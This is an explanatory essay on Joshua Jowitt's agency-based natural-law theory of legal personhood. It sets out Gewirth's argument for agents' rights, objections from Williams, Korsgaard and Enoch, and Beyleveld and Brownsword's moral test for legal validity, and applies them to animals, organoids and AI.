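# Joshua Jowitt's agency-based natural-law theory of legal personhood

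## Who counts as a legal person, and Jowitt's answer

Joshua Jowitt, a legal theorist at Newcastle University in England, argues that lawmakers are not free to decide who counts as a legal person. A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as able to hold legal rights or duties. Most lawyers think officials may give or refuse this status, called "legal personhood" or "legal personality", as they see fit. Jowitt holds that wherever a being needs the status to have legal rights, officials must give it to every agent, meaning every being that acts, or is disposed to act, voluntarily for purposes it has chosen. His argument draws on the American moral philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to show that agents contradict themselves if they deny other agents' basic rights. It also draws on the legal theory that Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword developed from Gewirth's ethics. Jowitt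 has applied the argument to animals, laboratory-grown human brain tissue and artificial intelligence.

### Persons and human beings

The division of the world into persons and things goes back to the *Institutes* of Gaius, a textbook of Roman law. Jowitt and the English judge Colin Birss retell this history in a 2024 article for *The Middle Templar*. They explain that the word "person" shares a root with "mask", and that whoever wears the mask becomes visible to the legal system. A thing has no rights because its owner's interests override everything else about it. A family pet is a thing in this sense. Naffine points out in *Who are Law's Persons?* (2003) that somebody who kills a pet may have damaged property but cannot have committed murder.

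Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, describes two main kinds of legal person in Western legal systems: natural persons, who are human beings from birth onwards, and artificial persons, such as companies and states. Jowitt and Birss use an English case to argue against inferring from this division that human beings are the real legal persons and companies are merely treated as if they were human.

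Gwyneth Bebb wanted to practise law, but in *Bebb v The Law Society* (1914) the court upheld the rule that kept women out of the profession. Jowitt and Birss report that one of its reasons was that Bebb might marry. The common law merged a wife's legal personhood into her husband's, and the court thought it improper to burden a hypothetical husband with contracts Bebb had made while single. Jowitt and Birss add that companies at the time had more rights than they have now, including the right to have a vote cast on their behalf at general elections where they were registered.

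So a human being could lose legal personhood on her wedding day while a company had it and, according to the article in *The Middle Templar*, voted. The court never denied that Bebb was human, and she kept other legal rights, such as the right not to be the victim of a crime. Those who accepted companies as legal persons didn't think companies were human either. In both cases, according to the article, officials granted or withheld particular rights because doing so seemed useful by the values and prejudices of their society. The article mostly describes how lawyers ordinarily understand legal personhood, including their view that officials have absolute discretion over it. Jowitt attacks that discretion in his own academic work.

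### The case for leaving it to officials

The strongest support for this discretion comes from legal positivism, the view that whether a rule is law depends on social facts, such as its enactment, and not necessarily on its moral merit. Jowitt's doctoral thesis, *The Necessary Moral Foundation of Law* (2018), begins with the nineteenth-century positivist John Austin, who defined a law as a political superior's command, backed by a sanction. Austin treated the existence of a law and its goodness as separate questions, partly because moral opinion has varied so much between ages, nations and individuals that he saw no common standard in it for testing laws.

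Applied to legal persons, this gives officials very wide discretion. The jurist John Salmond wrote that the law could "attribute the quality of personality to a purely imaginary being". Kurki (2022), in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, calls this the "anything-goes" approach and finds two arguments behind it. The first is deference to authority. Michael Hartney, whom Kurki quotes as its plainest defender, maintains that if a statute gives trees rights, then trees have legal rights, and no philosophical argument can prevail against the statute. The second is that if lawmakers can make a legal person of a company, which is invisible and intangible, it is hard to see what they could not make a legal person of.

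The positivist view, though, is attractive more because it makes clear to everyone what the law is than because it gives legislators freedom. A positivist could condemn the rule in *Bebb*, campaign against it, and still tell Bebb correctly what the courts would enforce. Anyone who says that such an unjust rule was never law has to explain what the judges were applying.

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who wanted to keep morality and politics out of legal theory, thought that the word "person" stands for nothing in the world. *Traditional Conceptions of the Legal Person and Nonhuman Animals* recounts that Kelsen saw the legal person as an artificial aid to thought, a name for a set of legal rights and duties that lawyers find convenient to treat as a unit. This goes further than the familiar remark that companies are fictions, because it applies to humans too. On Kelsen's view, the human being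 Gwyneth Bebb is a biological organism, but the legal person "Gwyneth Bebb" is a bundle of norms, exactly as a company is. If so, there is no natural fact about a being that its legal personhood could fail to match.

Kurki calls fewer legal persons fictions than Kelsen does. New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2017, but Kurki argues that a river cannot be wronged, held responsible or make a contract, so its personhood is a fiction and the arrangement is really something like a trust. Kurki accepts that fictions can be useful. An English court once treated Minorca as part of London so that a wrongfully imprisoned man could get justice. But Kurki's argument presupposes that some legal persons are not fictions, a distinction that Kelsen's argument does not allow.

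Pragmatists ask what purpose legal personhood would serve. American admiralty law treated ships as persons so that a claimant could sue the ship in port instead of chasing an owner across the Atlantic, and nobody needed a theory of what ships are. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) presents a general version of this position, in which lawmakers consider which rights and responsibilities it would be useful to assign to which systems in which settings. They can assign these separately instead of as the usual bundle. On this view, personhood is always the outcome of a collective decision. The approach is attractive because a court or parliament can settle a practical problem, such as who pays for a loss, without first settling what consciousness or agency is.

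One lawmaker could hold all of these views together, because they answer different questions. Positivism is about what makes a rule about persons valid, the fiction view is about what "person" refers to in such a rule, and pragmatism is about what should guide a legislator in writing one. Kelsen, for example, was a positivist who also believed that legal persons are artificial. The views do lead to different responses to a bad law. Suppose a parliament, following every proper procedure, strips left-handed people of legal personhood. A positivist would say that the statute is law, and might add that it is wicked. A pragmatist would object that it does more harm than good. The fiction view alone implies nothing for or against the statute. None of these views, as described so far, provides a ground for denying that left-handed people have lost their legal personhood.

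In *A constitutivist account of legal personality* (2026), Jowitt argues that existing approaches mistakenly treat the recognition of legal persons as a social fact separable from morality, and so assume positivism. The argument builds on Jowitt's handbook chapter *Bridging the gap between jurisprudence and questions of legal status* (2025), which discusses the theoretical assumptions, some of them unacknowledged, in scholarship on the legal status of animals.

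The charge must be stated carefully, because many writers on legal personhood do bring in morality. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates instrumental reasons for extending legal personhood, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, from inherent ones, which appeal to moral worth and autonomy. A legislator can act on inherent reasons and remain a positivist, because those reasons bear on what the rule should be, not on whether it is law. Jowitt objects to leaving morality out of the second question. This objection is unusual even among critics of positivism. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* includes the remark that the most extreme natural-law theorists would concede that moral relevance is not in itself a source of legal force. Jowitt, who in the doctoral thesis makes Gewirth's moral principle the ultimate source of law's authority over action, seems unlikely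 to concede this.

### Jowitt's thesis

Jowitt claims that agency is sufficient, but not necessary, for legal personhood in any legal system where a being needs that status to hold legal rights. Each part of this claim limits officials differently.

"Sufficient" means that an agent needs no further qualification for legal personhood. A married woman in 1914 was as much an agent as her husband, so marriage could not justify taking that status from her. Neither sex nor species is a ground for refusal, so a chimpanzee also qualifies if it chooses its ends and acts for them. Jowitt calls the relevant capacity noumenal, or bare, agency. In *The Desirability of Legal Rights for Novel Beings*, Jowitt (2021) defines it as the ability to choose to act for a desired end, beyond reflex or natural impulse, setting aside all of an agent's particular characteristics.

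Jowitt does not treat agency as necessary for legal personhood, so officials may also recognise legal persons that are not agents. The Whanganui River makes no choices, but the thesis still allows New Zealand to make it a legal person. Jowitt is more permissive here than Kurki, who thinks the river cannot be a legal person at all. The thesis is also consistent with Salmond's remark, which is about granting the status to things that seem not to merit it. Jowitt's thesis restricts only the refusal of personhood. A legislature that withholds the status, as Utah's did from AI systems in 2024, would have to be right that the excluded beings are not agents.

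The "where" clause makes the duty depend on how a legal system works. In New York's courts, only legal persons can have rights. The courts refused habeas corpus, the remedy against unlawful detention, to an elephant named Happy because the law classed her as property, not as a person. Jowitt (2023) discusses the case in *On the Legal Status of Human Cerebral Organoids*. In such a system, an agent who is denied legal personhood has no rights.

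The law could conceivably grant rights without personhood. Kurki argues in *Why Things Can Hold Rights* that on one leading theory, which ties rights to the interests that other people's duties protect, foetuses already hold some rights although most jurists do not regard them as natural persons. If the law treated agents the same way, officials could respect an agent's rights without calling it a person, and Jowitt's thesis would not oblige them to call it one. The definition of a legal person also matters. Some of the jurists Kurki surveys count anyone who holds a legal right or duty as a legal person, so the status follows from the right. Others, especially in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe, treat the status as a precondition of holding rights, and the clause fits their view best.

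This conditional form suggests that Jowitt's underlying concern is the duty to give legal effect to agents' rights, and that legal personhood matters to him because so many courts insist on it. It also means that his argument depends on two prior claims: that agents have such rights, and that a rule which ignores them is defective as law and not merely as policy.

### From the 2016 article to the second monograph

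According to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile* of Jowitt, the first publication on the subject was "Monkey See, Monkey Sue?", a 2016 article that applied Gewirth's principle to non-human agents. Jowitt's doctoral thesis at Durham University, supervised by Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson, followed in January 2018. The thesis is a work of general legal theory, and none of its six chapters is about who counts as a legal person. It mainly argues against inclusive positivism, whose defenders accept that a legal system may adopt moral tests for its laws but deny that it must. Jowitt's theory of legal personhood came from combining the two projects.

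Jowitt joined them in three articles from 2020 and 2021, whose conclusions differ in strength. *Assessing Contemporary Legislative Proposals for their compatibility with a natural law case* (2020) states the "sufficient, though not necessary" thesis, defends it against a narrower account of legal personhood by Joanna Bryson and colleagues, and concludes that a rule excluding noumenal agents cannot be a valid legal norm. *Legal rights for animals* (2020) calls rights for animals that are agents a logical necessity within any legal system. The 2021 article on novel beings, which include robots, cyborgs and medically enhanced humans, argues only that recognition is "at least morally desirable". This weaker conclusion is consistent with the stronger ones, but a reader could accept it without giving up positivism or accepting Jowitt's theory of law.

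The thesis won the European Award for Legal Theory and became Jowitt's book *Agency, Morality and Law*, which Hart published in 2023 with nearly the same chapter titles. The publisher describes the book as a "strong theory of natural law", in which a rule is legally valid only if it is morally permissible under Gewirth's principle. The April 2026 article set out a full account of legal personhood for legislators, and a second monograph, *Legal personality: a constitutivist approach*, is under contract with Hart.

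The title of that monograph reflects a change of label. In his 2020 article on AI, Jowitt made a "natural law case", and his Newcastle research briefing of November 2024, *The Moral and Legal Status of Human Neural Organoids*, still placed his research in the "contemporary secular natural law tradition". By 2026 the label was "constitutivist". Constitutivists hold that moral requirements are contained in what it is to be an agent. The Bonavero Institute of Human Rights used the new label when it announced Jowitt's Oxford talk, *A constitutivist account of legal personhood and nonhuman rights*, but presented the work as a continuation of the earlier book.

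The core of the theory seems to have survived the change. The 2020 and 2026 articles state the thesis in almost the same words, with the same "where" clause, and both take their moral foundation from Gewirth. The labels "natural law" and "constitutivist" are compatible, because the first describes how Jowitt connects law with morality and the second describes where he thinks morality comes from. Jowitt was also using the language of "moral patients", meaning beings to which others owe moral duties, before the 2026 article. The introduction to his 2021 article, which the blog post *Thing Rights* (2022) reprints, refers to Gewirth's test for "moral patiency".

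The account has changed in two ways. Jowitt now divides legal persons into a core that legislators must recognise and a penumbra that they may recognise, which spells out what "sufficient, though not necessary" had implied. The emphasis has also shifted towards the legislator's duty. In 2020 Jowitt said outright in a summary of the argument that an exclusionary rule could not be valid law, while the summary of the 2026 article refers to a "positive obligation" to recognise core persons. Jowitt is probably still claiming more than that legislators ought to do better, since the 2026 position still rejects the positivist account of validity and holds that legal personhood has a "mind-independent aspect", one that does not depend on what officials think.

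## First step: showing that every agent has rights

Jowitt thinks Gewirth found the common moral standard that Austin could not see. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth defended the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC), which requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as its own. Jowitt explains that Gewirth looked for something shared by everyone to whom a moral rule applies, because he could not start from a moral principle, since people disagree about those, or check one against observations as a scientist might. Gewirth settled on action because all moral codes, however much they differ, are about what to do.

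Only what an agent does voluntarily and for a purpose counts as action here. A sneeze is not an action, and neither is falling downstairs after a push.

### The argument in three stages

Gewirth did not explicitly divide the argument into stages. Beyleveld recalls in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that he divided it into three in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality*, his 1991 defence of Gewirth, and Jowitt's thesis adopts the same stages. Capps and Pattinson, who both accept the argument, give the clearest outline in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism*. Beyleveld calls the agent in the argument Agnes. Suppose that Agnes walks to the library to borrow a novel.

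**The first stage moves from acting to valuing freedom and well-being.** Agnes has chosen to borrow the novel, so she must regard borrowing it as good, in the sense that it is worth achieving by some standard of her own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example of a burglar, who regards stealing as good in this sense. Agnes needs a library card just for this errand. Whatever she wanted to do, she would also need to be alive, reasonably clear-headed and not locked in her house. These general needs are the generic conditions of agency. Since she needs them for any purpose, she must accept that she ought to defend her possession of them, unless she is willing to let her general ability to act suffer.

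Gewirth divides these conditions into freedom and well-being. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice, which coercion, deception or addiction can take away. Well-being has three levels. The basic level covers what an agent needs to act at all, such as life, health and food. The "nonsubtractive" level covers what it needs to keep its present abilities, such as not being robbed or lied to. The "additive" level covers what would extend those abilities, such as education and income. When rights conflict, the right to the more necessary condition takes priority.

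**The second stage moves from valuing these things to claiming a right to them.** Suppose Agnes's neighbour Brian is thinking of locking her in. Agnes has accepted that she ought to defend her freedom, so according to the argument she must also hold that Brian ought not to take it away against her will. If she collapses on the way to the library and cannot help herself, she must hold that he ought to help her if she wants him to. In holding that other people owe her these things, she claims a right to them. She can release Brian from his duty, for instance by asking him to lock her in until she has finished her tax return. Her claim is not yet a moral one, because so far she is only protecting her own ability to act.

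In the third stage, Agnes must say why she has this right. Gewirth answers, in his Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency, that being an agent must be reason enough. She must therefore grant the same right to every other agent, including Brian. She may not lock him in his house to make sure she gets the last copy of the novel. If she passes him drowning in the canal, she must throw him a rope if she can do so safely. Capps and Pattinson limit this duty to help to cases where Brian cannot save himself and Agnes can help him without giving up something equally necessary to her own agency.

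The last stage uses a simple logical principle:

> If *a* has *P* because *a* has *Q*, and *Q* is sufficient for having *P*, then everything that has *Q* has *P*.

Here *P* is having rights to freedom and well-being, and *Q* is being an agent. The principle alone doesn't show that *Q* should be agency. Agnes might say that she has her rights because she is human, and then universalising would give rights only to humans.

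The Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency is meant to stop Agnes from basing her rights on being human. If her rights depended on that, she would have to accept that she would have no rights if she were not human. But stages one and two relied only on her acting for purposes, so she would have had to make the same claim as a member of another species. If she makes the claim depend on being human, she denies something she must accept. The same reasoning rules out basing her rights on her origin, such as whether she was born or made.

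Every agent has the same rights, although what satisfies those rights can differ. Beyleveld points out that human agents need air of a certain composition, while agents with a different biology might not. Similarly, peanuts that nourish one agent may kill another.

### What the argument proves

An argument is dialectical, in Gewirth's sense, if it starts from what somebody claims and works out what that person must then accept. It is dialectically necessary if every agent has to make the starting claim. "I act for purposes" qualifies, because sincerely denying it is itself an act done for a purpose. It is not enough for many people to believe a claim, as they may with "All human beings are equal."

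This method limits what Gewirth can conclude. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, he strictly speaking concludes only that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, not that they do. Gewirth thought this gap harmless because what a rational agent ought to do is what it is rationally justified in thinking it ought to do. Beyleveld explicitly adds a separate premise to cross the gap, which is that if Agnes must accept a principle, the principle binds her.

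A belief that no agent can coherently give up could still be false, for all the method shows. This matters to Jowitt because his thesis maintains that a natural law theory needs moral truths as well as a way for reason to find them. In practice, the gap may not help a reluctant legislator much. Legislators and judges are agents, and if they cannot coherently deny that another agent has rights, they cannot coherently refuse to recognise those rights. But the "mind-independent aspect" of legal personhood, which Jowitt defends in the 2026 article, then has to be understood modestly. The case for an agent's rights would still depend on what agents must think, even though the rights would not depend on what officials happen to think.

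In Beyleveld's account, an agent who rejects the PGC misunderstands what it is to be an agent. The argument does not show that wrongdoers stop being agents or that they have made a mistake in formal logic. Beyleveld admits that the 1991 book sometimes described the requirement to accept the PGC as a logical one when it might have been better not to. Jowitt's thesis still often describes the agent's mistake as a logical contradiction, which makes the argument sound more like formal logic than it is.

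### Is the PGC a categorical imperative?

A hypothetical imperative applies to people only if they want a particular thing, so they can escape it by giving up that want, while a categorical imperative applies whatever they want. The British philosopher Philippa Foot compared morality with etiquette, whose rules sound unconditional but give reasons to act only to people who care about them. She thought that people who see no reason to be moral may be villains without being inconsistent.

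Jowitt has described the PGC as both a categorical and a hypothetical imperative. In the thesis, Jowitt calls it categorical because agents cannot alter the conditions of their own agency, then warns against thinking that Gewirth was trying to prove a categorical imperative, and later treats it as categorically binding again. In one passage, Jowitt attributes to Beyleveld the view that the PGC is not a true categorical imperative, because it applies only to agents who value their agency, but adds that this makes almost no difference for legal purposes. The 2021 article on novel beings describes Gewirth's theory as providing a "universally applicable hypothetical imperative". In his retrospective chapter, however, Beyleveld identifies the PGC with Kant's Categorical Imperative.

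Part of the confusion comes from stage one, which contains a condition. Agnes ought to defend her freedom unless she is willing to lose it. Beyleveld argues that every agent must accept this conditional statement, whatever it wants. He does not assume that agents necessarily want to remain agents. The PGC that eventually follows does not have this condition. If Agnes stops caring about her own freedom, she may give it up, but she still may not lock Brian in.

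So the PGC cannot be an ordinary hypothetical imperative. If it meant "respect Brian's freedom if you value your own", it would often be bad advice, because Agnes could lock Brian in without harming her own ability to act. Jowitt's 2021 phrase makes better sense as a description of where the principle comes from: reasoning about means and ends that every agent has to accept. The distinction matters because the PGC has to override the law's demands in the next step of his theory, and a legislator could otherwise reply, following Foot, that the principle applies only to people who care about it.

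### From needing something to having a right to it

Most critics, according to Beyleveld, accept that it would be irrational for Agnes not to look after her own agency, but they object to the steps that follow. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an agent could badly want others not to interfere without thinking that they ought not to. Agnes would not then have to say that Brian may lock her in, because she could lay down no rule for Brian at all.

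Jowitt replies that someone who is silent about interference cannot care whether her purposes succeed, which conflicts with Williams's own view that people pursue things because they see some good in them. Jowitt also argues that Brian still has to decide whether to interfere with Agnes. If he interferes, he gives up his own claim to be left alone, and if he refrains, he recognises her claim.

Neither reply seems to succeed. A chess player may do everything she can to protect her queen without thinking that her opponent ought not to take it. Agnes's freedom matters far more to her than a queen would, but it isn't obvious why wanting something more should give her a claim on others. Brian might leave Agnes alone only because he is busy or afraid of her dog. By interfering, he abandons a claim only if he has already made one, and Williams denies that he has to make one.

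Beyleveld offers better arguments. One is that Agnes cannot do what she has accepted she ought to do if Brian takes away the means to do it, so she must hold that he ought not to take them away. The chess example is an objection to this argument too, since the player must also accept that she ought to protect her queen if she wants to win. Another, the Argument from Attitudinal Consistency, is that Agnes must be opposed to interference against her will, and that claiming a right is the only position that requires this attitude. Beyleveld says that nobody has commented on this argument.

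A third, more recent argument begins with the supposition that Agnes decides to treat everyone impartially. She would then have to give Brian's need to defend his freedom the same weight as her own, and so recognise that he has a right to it. Beyleveld reasons that impartiality could not have this effect unless Agnes's commitment to her own freedom already amounted to claiming a right. The argument is ingenious, but a critic can answer that Agnes recognises Brian's right only because she has become impartial. Someone who agrees to count Brian's needs equally has taken on a new concern for him. The second stage therefore remains disputed, and Jowitt's replies to Williams do not settle it.

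That does not necessarily defeat the argument. Beyleveld holds that it can skip stage two and apply the reasoning of stage three directly to Agnes's acceptance that she ought to defend her agency. The argument then depends more on whether stage three works.

### From one agent's right to every agent's

Gewirth needs to show that each agent must accept the rights of all agents, which Beyleveld calls "collective" universality. He counts this among the few propositions on which the PGC depends. It is a stronger result than "distributive" universality, which is only that each agent must claim its own rights. Agnes can agree that Brian must claim rights for himself, just as she does, and still ask why his claim should matter to her. Similarly, two bidders at an auction each have reason to try to win, but neither has reason to help the other.

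The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard has similarly argued that universalising self-interest shows only that if it is rational for me to pursue my interests, it is rational for you to pursue yours. Jowitt answers that respect for other agents is necessary. But Korsgaard disputes that claim, so his answer restates the conclusion.

Beyleveld concedes to the critics that if Agnes's need for her own freedom were what justified her claim, she would have to respect Brian's freedom only if she needed Brian to be free, and she may not. But he denies that this is the argument. In his view, Agnes's needs determine what she must claim a right to, but she must claim it because she understands herself as an agent, and Brian is an agent too. Beyleveld blames some of the confusion on Gewirth, who called Agnes's claim "prudential" both because it concerned her needs and because the argument had not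 yet shown that Brian's commitments bound her.

Whether this works depends on the Argument from the Sufficiency of Agency, which seems stronger against some opponents than others. In this argument, Agnes has to imagine lacking the property on which she bases her rights. She can easily do this if the property is being human. But if she bases her rights on being Agnes, she can't imagine lacking that property in the same way, so the contradiction is harder to produce. In a version of this objection that Beyleveld attributes to J. Scheuermann, Agnes always reasons as the particular agent she is, not as an example of agents in general.

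Beyleveld replies that nobody can be a particular agent without being an agent, with the capacities for choosing, believing and reasoning that this involves. Agnes therefore cannot understand herself as a particular agent without understanding herself as an agent. Andrew Chitty raised a related worry, that universalising Agnes's claim might only put Brian's freedom at her disposal as well as her own. Beyleveld answers that Agnes has authority over her own freedom because she is an agent, so Brian must have the same authority over his. These replies show that Agnes must recognise herself as one agent among others. It is less clear that she must base her claim on this fact rather than on her being the agent whose freedom is at stake, so a determined egoist could still resist the argument.

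Legislators are rarely egoists of this kind, however. Jowitt's usual opponent already recognises other people's rights but refuses to extend them beyond human beings. If stage two is sound, the argument is much more effective against this opponent, because it doesn't rely on agents being human. Such a legislator might say that human rights rest on something else, such as fellowship among humans. Richard Friedman similarly asked why agents should base their rights on Gewirth's argument when they could choose other grounds. Jowitt replies that an agent needs its freedom whichever grounds it prefers. This reply succeeds against Friedman if agency does supply a reason for rights, because an extra reason for human rights would not cancel that one.

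### Declining to care about being an agent

David Enoch's objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) applies even if every stage of the argument is valid. Being an agent might commit someone to the PGC without giving them a reason to care about being an agent, just as the rules of chess govern how to play without giving anyone a reason to play. Enoch imagines someone content to be a "shmagent", who does much of what agents do but lacks whatever commitments are supposed to come with agency.

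In the thesis, Jowitt answers that people can leave a game of chess but cannot leave agency by choice, because choosing to leave is itself an action. Even a person who plans suicide needs the conditions of agency to carry it out. This is Jowitt's best reply, and it shows that Enoch cannot treat agency as one optional activity among many. But it does not fully answer Enoch, because a prisoner whose guards make him play chess cannot leave the game either and may still see no reason to play well.

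Jowitt also argues that "shmagent" is just another word for "agent", as a German sentence about snow can mean the same as an English one. But Enoch defines the shmagent as lacking commitments that agents have, so the words differ in meaning. Jowitt may be entitled to say that no such being is possible, but that would need a separate argument. Jowitt also accuses Enoch of inconsistency, because Enoch's later book *Taking Morality Seriously* connects moral truths with deliberation. Enoch claims there that people who deliberate are justified in believing that such truths exist. He can say this without holding that deliberation or agency is their source.

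Beyleveld avoids part of the problem by holding that Agnes remains an agent even if she rejects the PGC. The requirement to accept it comes from understanding what it is to be an agent, and agents can misunderstand themselves. Jowitt's 2026 formulation places moral principles within the concept of an agent. This makes it closer to the kind of theory Enoch attacked, although it could be read in Beyleveld's way.

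Enoch could then ask why Agnes should care about understanding herself. Beyleveld thinks this question is incoherent because it assumes that Agnes can have motives for acting while implying that she is not an agent. He concludes that a requirement an agent must accept to understand itself needs no further support, but this is what Enoch disputes. If the earlier stages are sound, Beyleveld's reply shows that an agent who rejects the PGC would be confused, but philosophers still disagree about whether everyone has a binding reason to avoid that confusion.

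Another worry is that some intelligent creatures might never have been agents in the required sense. They might appear to deliberate and choose but lack the commitments from which a constitutivist derives morality, so they would not have to give up agency to escape the argument. Jowitt has a reasonable defence, because bare agency requires so little that these creatures would already have it if they really do choose, however strange their psychology. But this very thin notion of agency then has to support the whole derivation, including the two disputed moves to rights and then to everyone's rights.

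### An argument with an extra premise

Beyleveld has also developed dialectically contingent arguments for people who reject the full derivation. These start from a premise that many people accept but an agent could deny. One argument combines stage one with the premise that all agents deserve equal concern and respect. Anyone who accepts both must take every agent's need for freedom and well-being as seriously as their own, and so accept the PGC. Another starts from Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which declares all human beings equal in dignity and rights. Since nobody can sincerely grant a right while denying the means to exercise it, Beyleveld concludes that the PGC must govern the whole human rights system.

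This argument is much easier to accept, and it may be all a human rights lawyer needs. Jowitt probably needs more, because a premise about human beings doesn't by itself give rights to a chimpanzee that is an agent. A premise about all agents would, but a legislator who wants to reserve legal personhood for humans has no reason to accept that premise at the start.

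## Second step: testing whether a rule about legal persons is valid law

If the PGC is sound, a legislator who denies an agent's rights does wrong. A positivist can agree and still call the legislator's statute law. Jowitt therefore needs another argument to show that the statute is not law. He takes most of it from Beyleveld and Brownsword's *Law as a Moral Judgment* (1986).

### From a moral principle to a test of law

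The argument that Jowitt gives in the doctoral thesis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Law is the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to rules.
2. A rule can do this only if it gives the agents it addresses an adequate reason to comply.
3. The PGC gives every agent a reason not to violate it, and this reason overrides every reason on the other side.
4. So a rule that violates the PGC cannot give agents an adequate reason to comply, and is not law.

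Capps and Pattinson trace the definition in premise 1 to the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Jowitt uses it because it leaves open where the force of legal rules comes from, so positivists and natural lawyers can both start from it. The word "enterprise" suggests that law has a purpose, which some positivists would question. A review of Scott Hershovitz's *Law is a Moral Practice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists Kelsen and H.L.A. Hart, the leading English positivist of the twentieth century, among those who reject Hershovitz's view that legal practices are tools for adjusting moral relationships. But Jowitt's definition assumes much less. Hart thought that wherever there is law, some conduct is no longer optional, so he could probably accept premise 1.

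Premise 2 is harder to accept, because an "adequate reason" to comply with a rule could be either a motive or a justification. The threat of prison gives most people a motive, however unjust the rule is. Kurki names slaves and women as the main historical examples of human beings denied full legal personhood, and the rules that excluded them controlled people's behaviour for centuries. So Jowitt must mean a justification. It is natural to want this from a theory of law's authority, since a robber can also make people do things. But premise 1 then doesn't support premise 2, because officials can subject people to rules that nobody is justified in obeying.

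Some positivists try to explain how law gives reasons for action. Jotwell's *On (Not) Explaining Law's Reason-Giving Power* names Jules Coleman and Scott Shapiro, and describes their attempt as a little ironic because positivism is known for separating law from morality. Jowitt's argument has more force against these positivists than against those who think law only claims to give such reasons.

Premise 3 depends on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, if a judge tells a juror to ignore a newspaper report, the juror has a reason not to act on what she read, even if it convinced her. Jowitt thinks the PGC excludes any reason a statute might provide for violating another agent's rights.

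### The two conditions

Hart called the test by which a legal system identifies its laws a "rule of recognition". Jowitt adopts Beyleveld and Brownsword's version, in which a rule is valid only if there is a moral right to lay it down and try to enforce it. For there to be such a right, the PGC must give officials the authority to make the rule, and what the rule prescribes must also comply with the PGC.

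Beyleveld and Brownsword distinguish three ways in which officials can use their position. Officials have "theoretical" authority when their acts comply with the PGC, and "practical" authority when they have sincerely tried to apply it. Officials who do not seriously try to apply it abuse their authority, and Jowitt regards their rules as *ultra vires*, or beyond their powers. He compares this limit to a bill of rights, which also restricts what a legislature can enact.

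But hardly any legislators have heard of the PGC, so on a literal reading, almost no official who made an honest moral mistake would ever have had practical authority. The category makes more sense if it includes anyone who seriously tries to respect the basic rights of everybody affected.

The test allows laws to differ between countries. Jowitt repeats an example from Beyleveld and Brownsword about a rule that lets people keep crops they do not need. The rule is permissible in a society with plenty of food, but it could not be law where food is scarce, because it would leave people who cannot feed themselves to starve.

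The PGC also leaves officials some choices within one society. For example, it doesn't settle which side of the road people should drive on, although somebody has to decide. Beyleveld and Brownsword allow reasonable disagreement where a rule affects several rights to an uncertain extent, or where the PGC is so complex to apply that the result is open to doubt. A limit on pesticides might raise both problems. In such cases, the rule officials choose can have the force of law even though others reasonably prefer a different one.

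Judges have to apply the test too. Jowitt rejects the orthodox view that they should keep moral judgment out of deciding what the law is. They must make a serious effort to find the facts and apply the PGC, hear both sides, stay out of cases in which they have an interest, and publish intelligible reasons. One objection is that people could no longer rely on what a statute says. Jowitt replies that agents need to be able to plan, so the PGC itself requires officials to follow publicly known rules. This protects people from erratic officials, but gives less help to someone who has read the statute and cannot tell whether a court will find it morally permissible.

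### A statute that excludes agents

In the earlier example, a parliament strips left-handed people of legal personhood. If its courts allow only legal persons to have rights, an employer could refuse to pay a left-handed woman, and she could not sue. The statute fails the content condition because it removes legal protection from the freedom and well-being of agents. It also fails the authority condition, since nobody who seriously applied the PGC could conclude that left-handed people are not agents. If the woman sued and her employer pleaded that she was not a person, the judge should reject the plea.

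Jowitt can say something similar about the judges in *Bebb*. If the rule they applied violated the PGC, it lacked the authority of law even though officials accepted and enforced it.

But invalidating a statute may not be enough to make somebody a legal person. Left-handed people would regain the status they had before parliament acted, but a class of agents whom the law had never recognised would have no earlier status to regain. Jowitt therefore needs the PGC to require officials to act, not only to forbid them from enacting certain rules. In his thesis, he argues that the PGC can create positive legal duties, and that the state is often better placed than individuals to carry them out. The "positive obligation" to recognise legal persons in his 2026 article probably needs a basis of this kind.

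A sincere mistake is harder to handle. Suppose a parliament excludes all great apes from legal personhood because it concluded, after careful inquiry, that none of them is an agent, but some are. Its members tried to apply the PGC, so they have practical authority, but the statute denies some agents their rights. A valid rule must meet both conditions, so the statute is invalid on a literal reading.

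On this reading, practical authority would make very little difference. Officials would have it because of their sincere attempt, but their rule would still be void if the attempt had led them to violate somebody's rights. More plausibly, the content condition excludes only violations that officials could not reasonably defend. This fits the link Beyleveld and Brownsword make between practical authority and rational defensibility, and their allowance for complex cases.

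On the more lenient reading, the statute about apes could be valid law. But Jowitt would then have to give up his 2020 article's claim that a functioning legal system must recognise every noumenal agent. He could say only that officials may not exclude a being unless they have reasonable grounds to think it is not an agent. That would still limit legislatures significantly, but it would allow some agents to be lawfully left without rights.

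Sincerity would not excuse every mistake. Capps and Pattinson argue that the PGC requires people to treat whatever appears to be an agent as an agent. If the parliament had seen good evidence that apes choose their ends and had dismissed it because apes are not human, it could hardly claim to have applied the PGC seriously.

The statute might also stop being law as evidence accumulated, without anyone repealing it. Jowitt accepts that rules can need regular updates to stay compatible with the PGC when technology changes rapidly. But a judge would find it hard to say when the exclusion of apes had stopped being law.

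### Kelsen and Hart

Kelsen traced each legal rule's validity to a higher rule. Jowitt illustrates this with a Scottish statute on licensing. The Scotland Act 1998 gave the Scottish Parliament the power to enact it. That Act was valid because the Westminster Parliament enacted it, and Westminster's power rests on parliamentary sovereignty. Here the chain ends in what Kelsen called a "basic norm", which lawyers have to presuppose.

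Jowitt asks why anyone should accept the basic norm. Kelsen conceded that a legal system's rules are valid only if people obey the system to some minimum extent. Jowitt infers that people need a standard for judging whether to obey, and he proposes the PGC as that standard. This inference seems mistaken, because Kelsen's condition is about whether people comply, and they may comply from fear or habit without judging the system.

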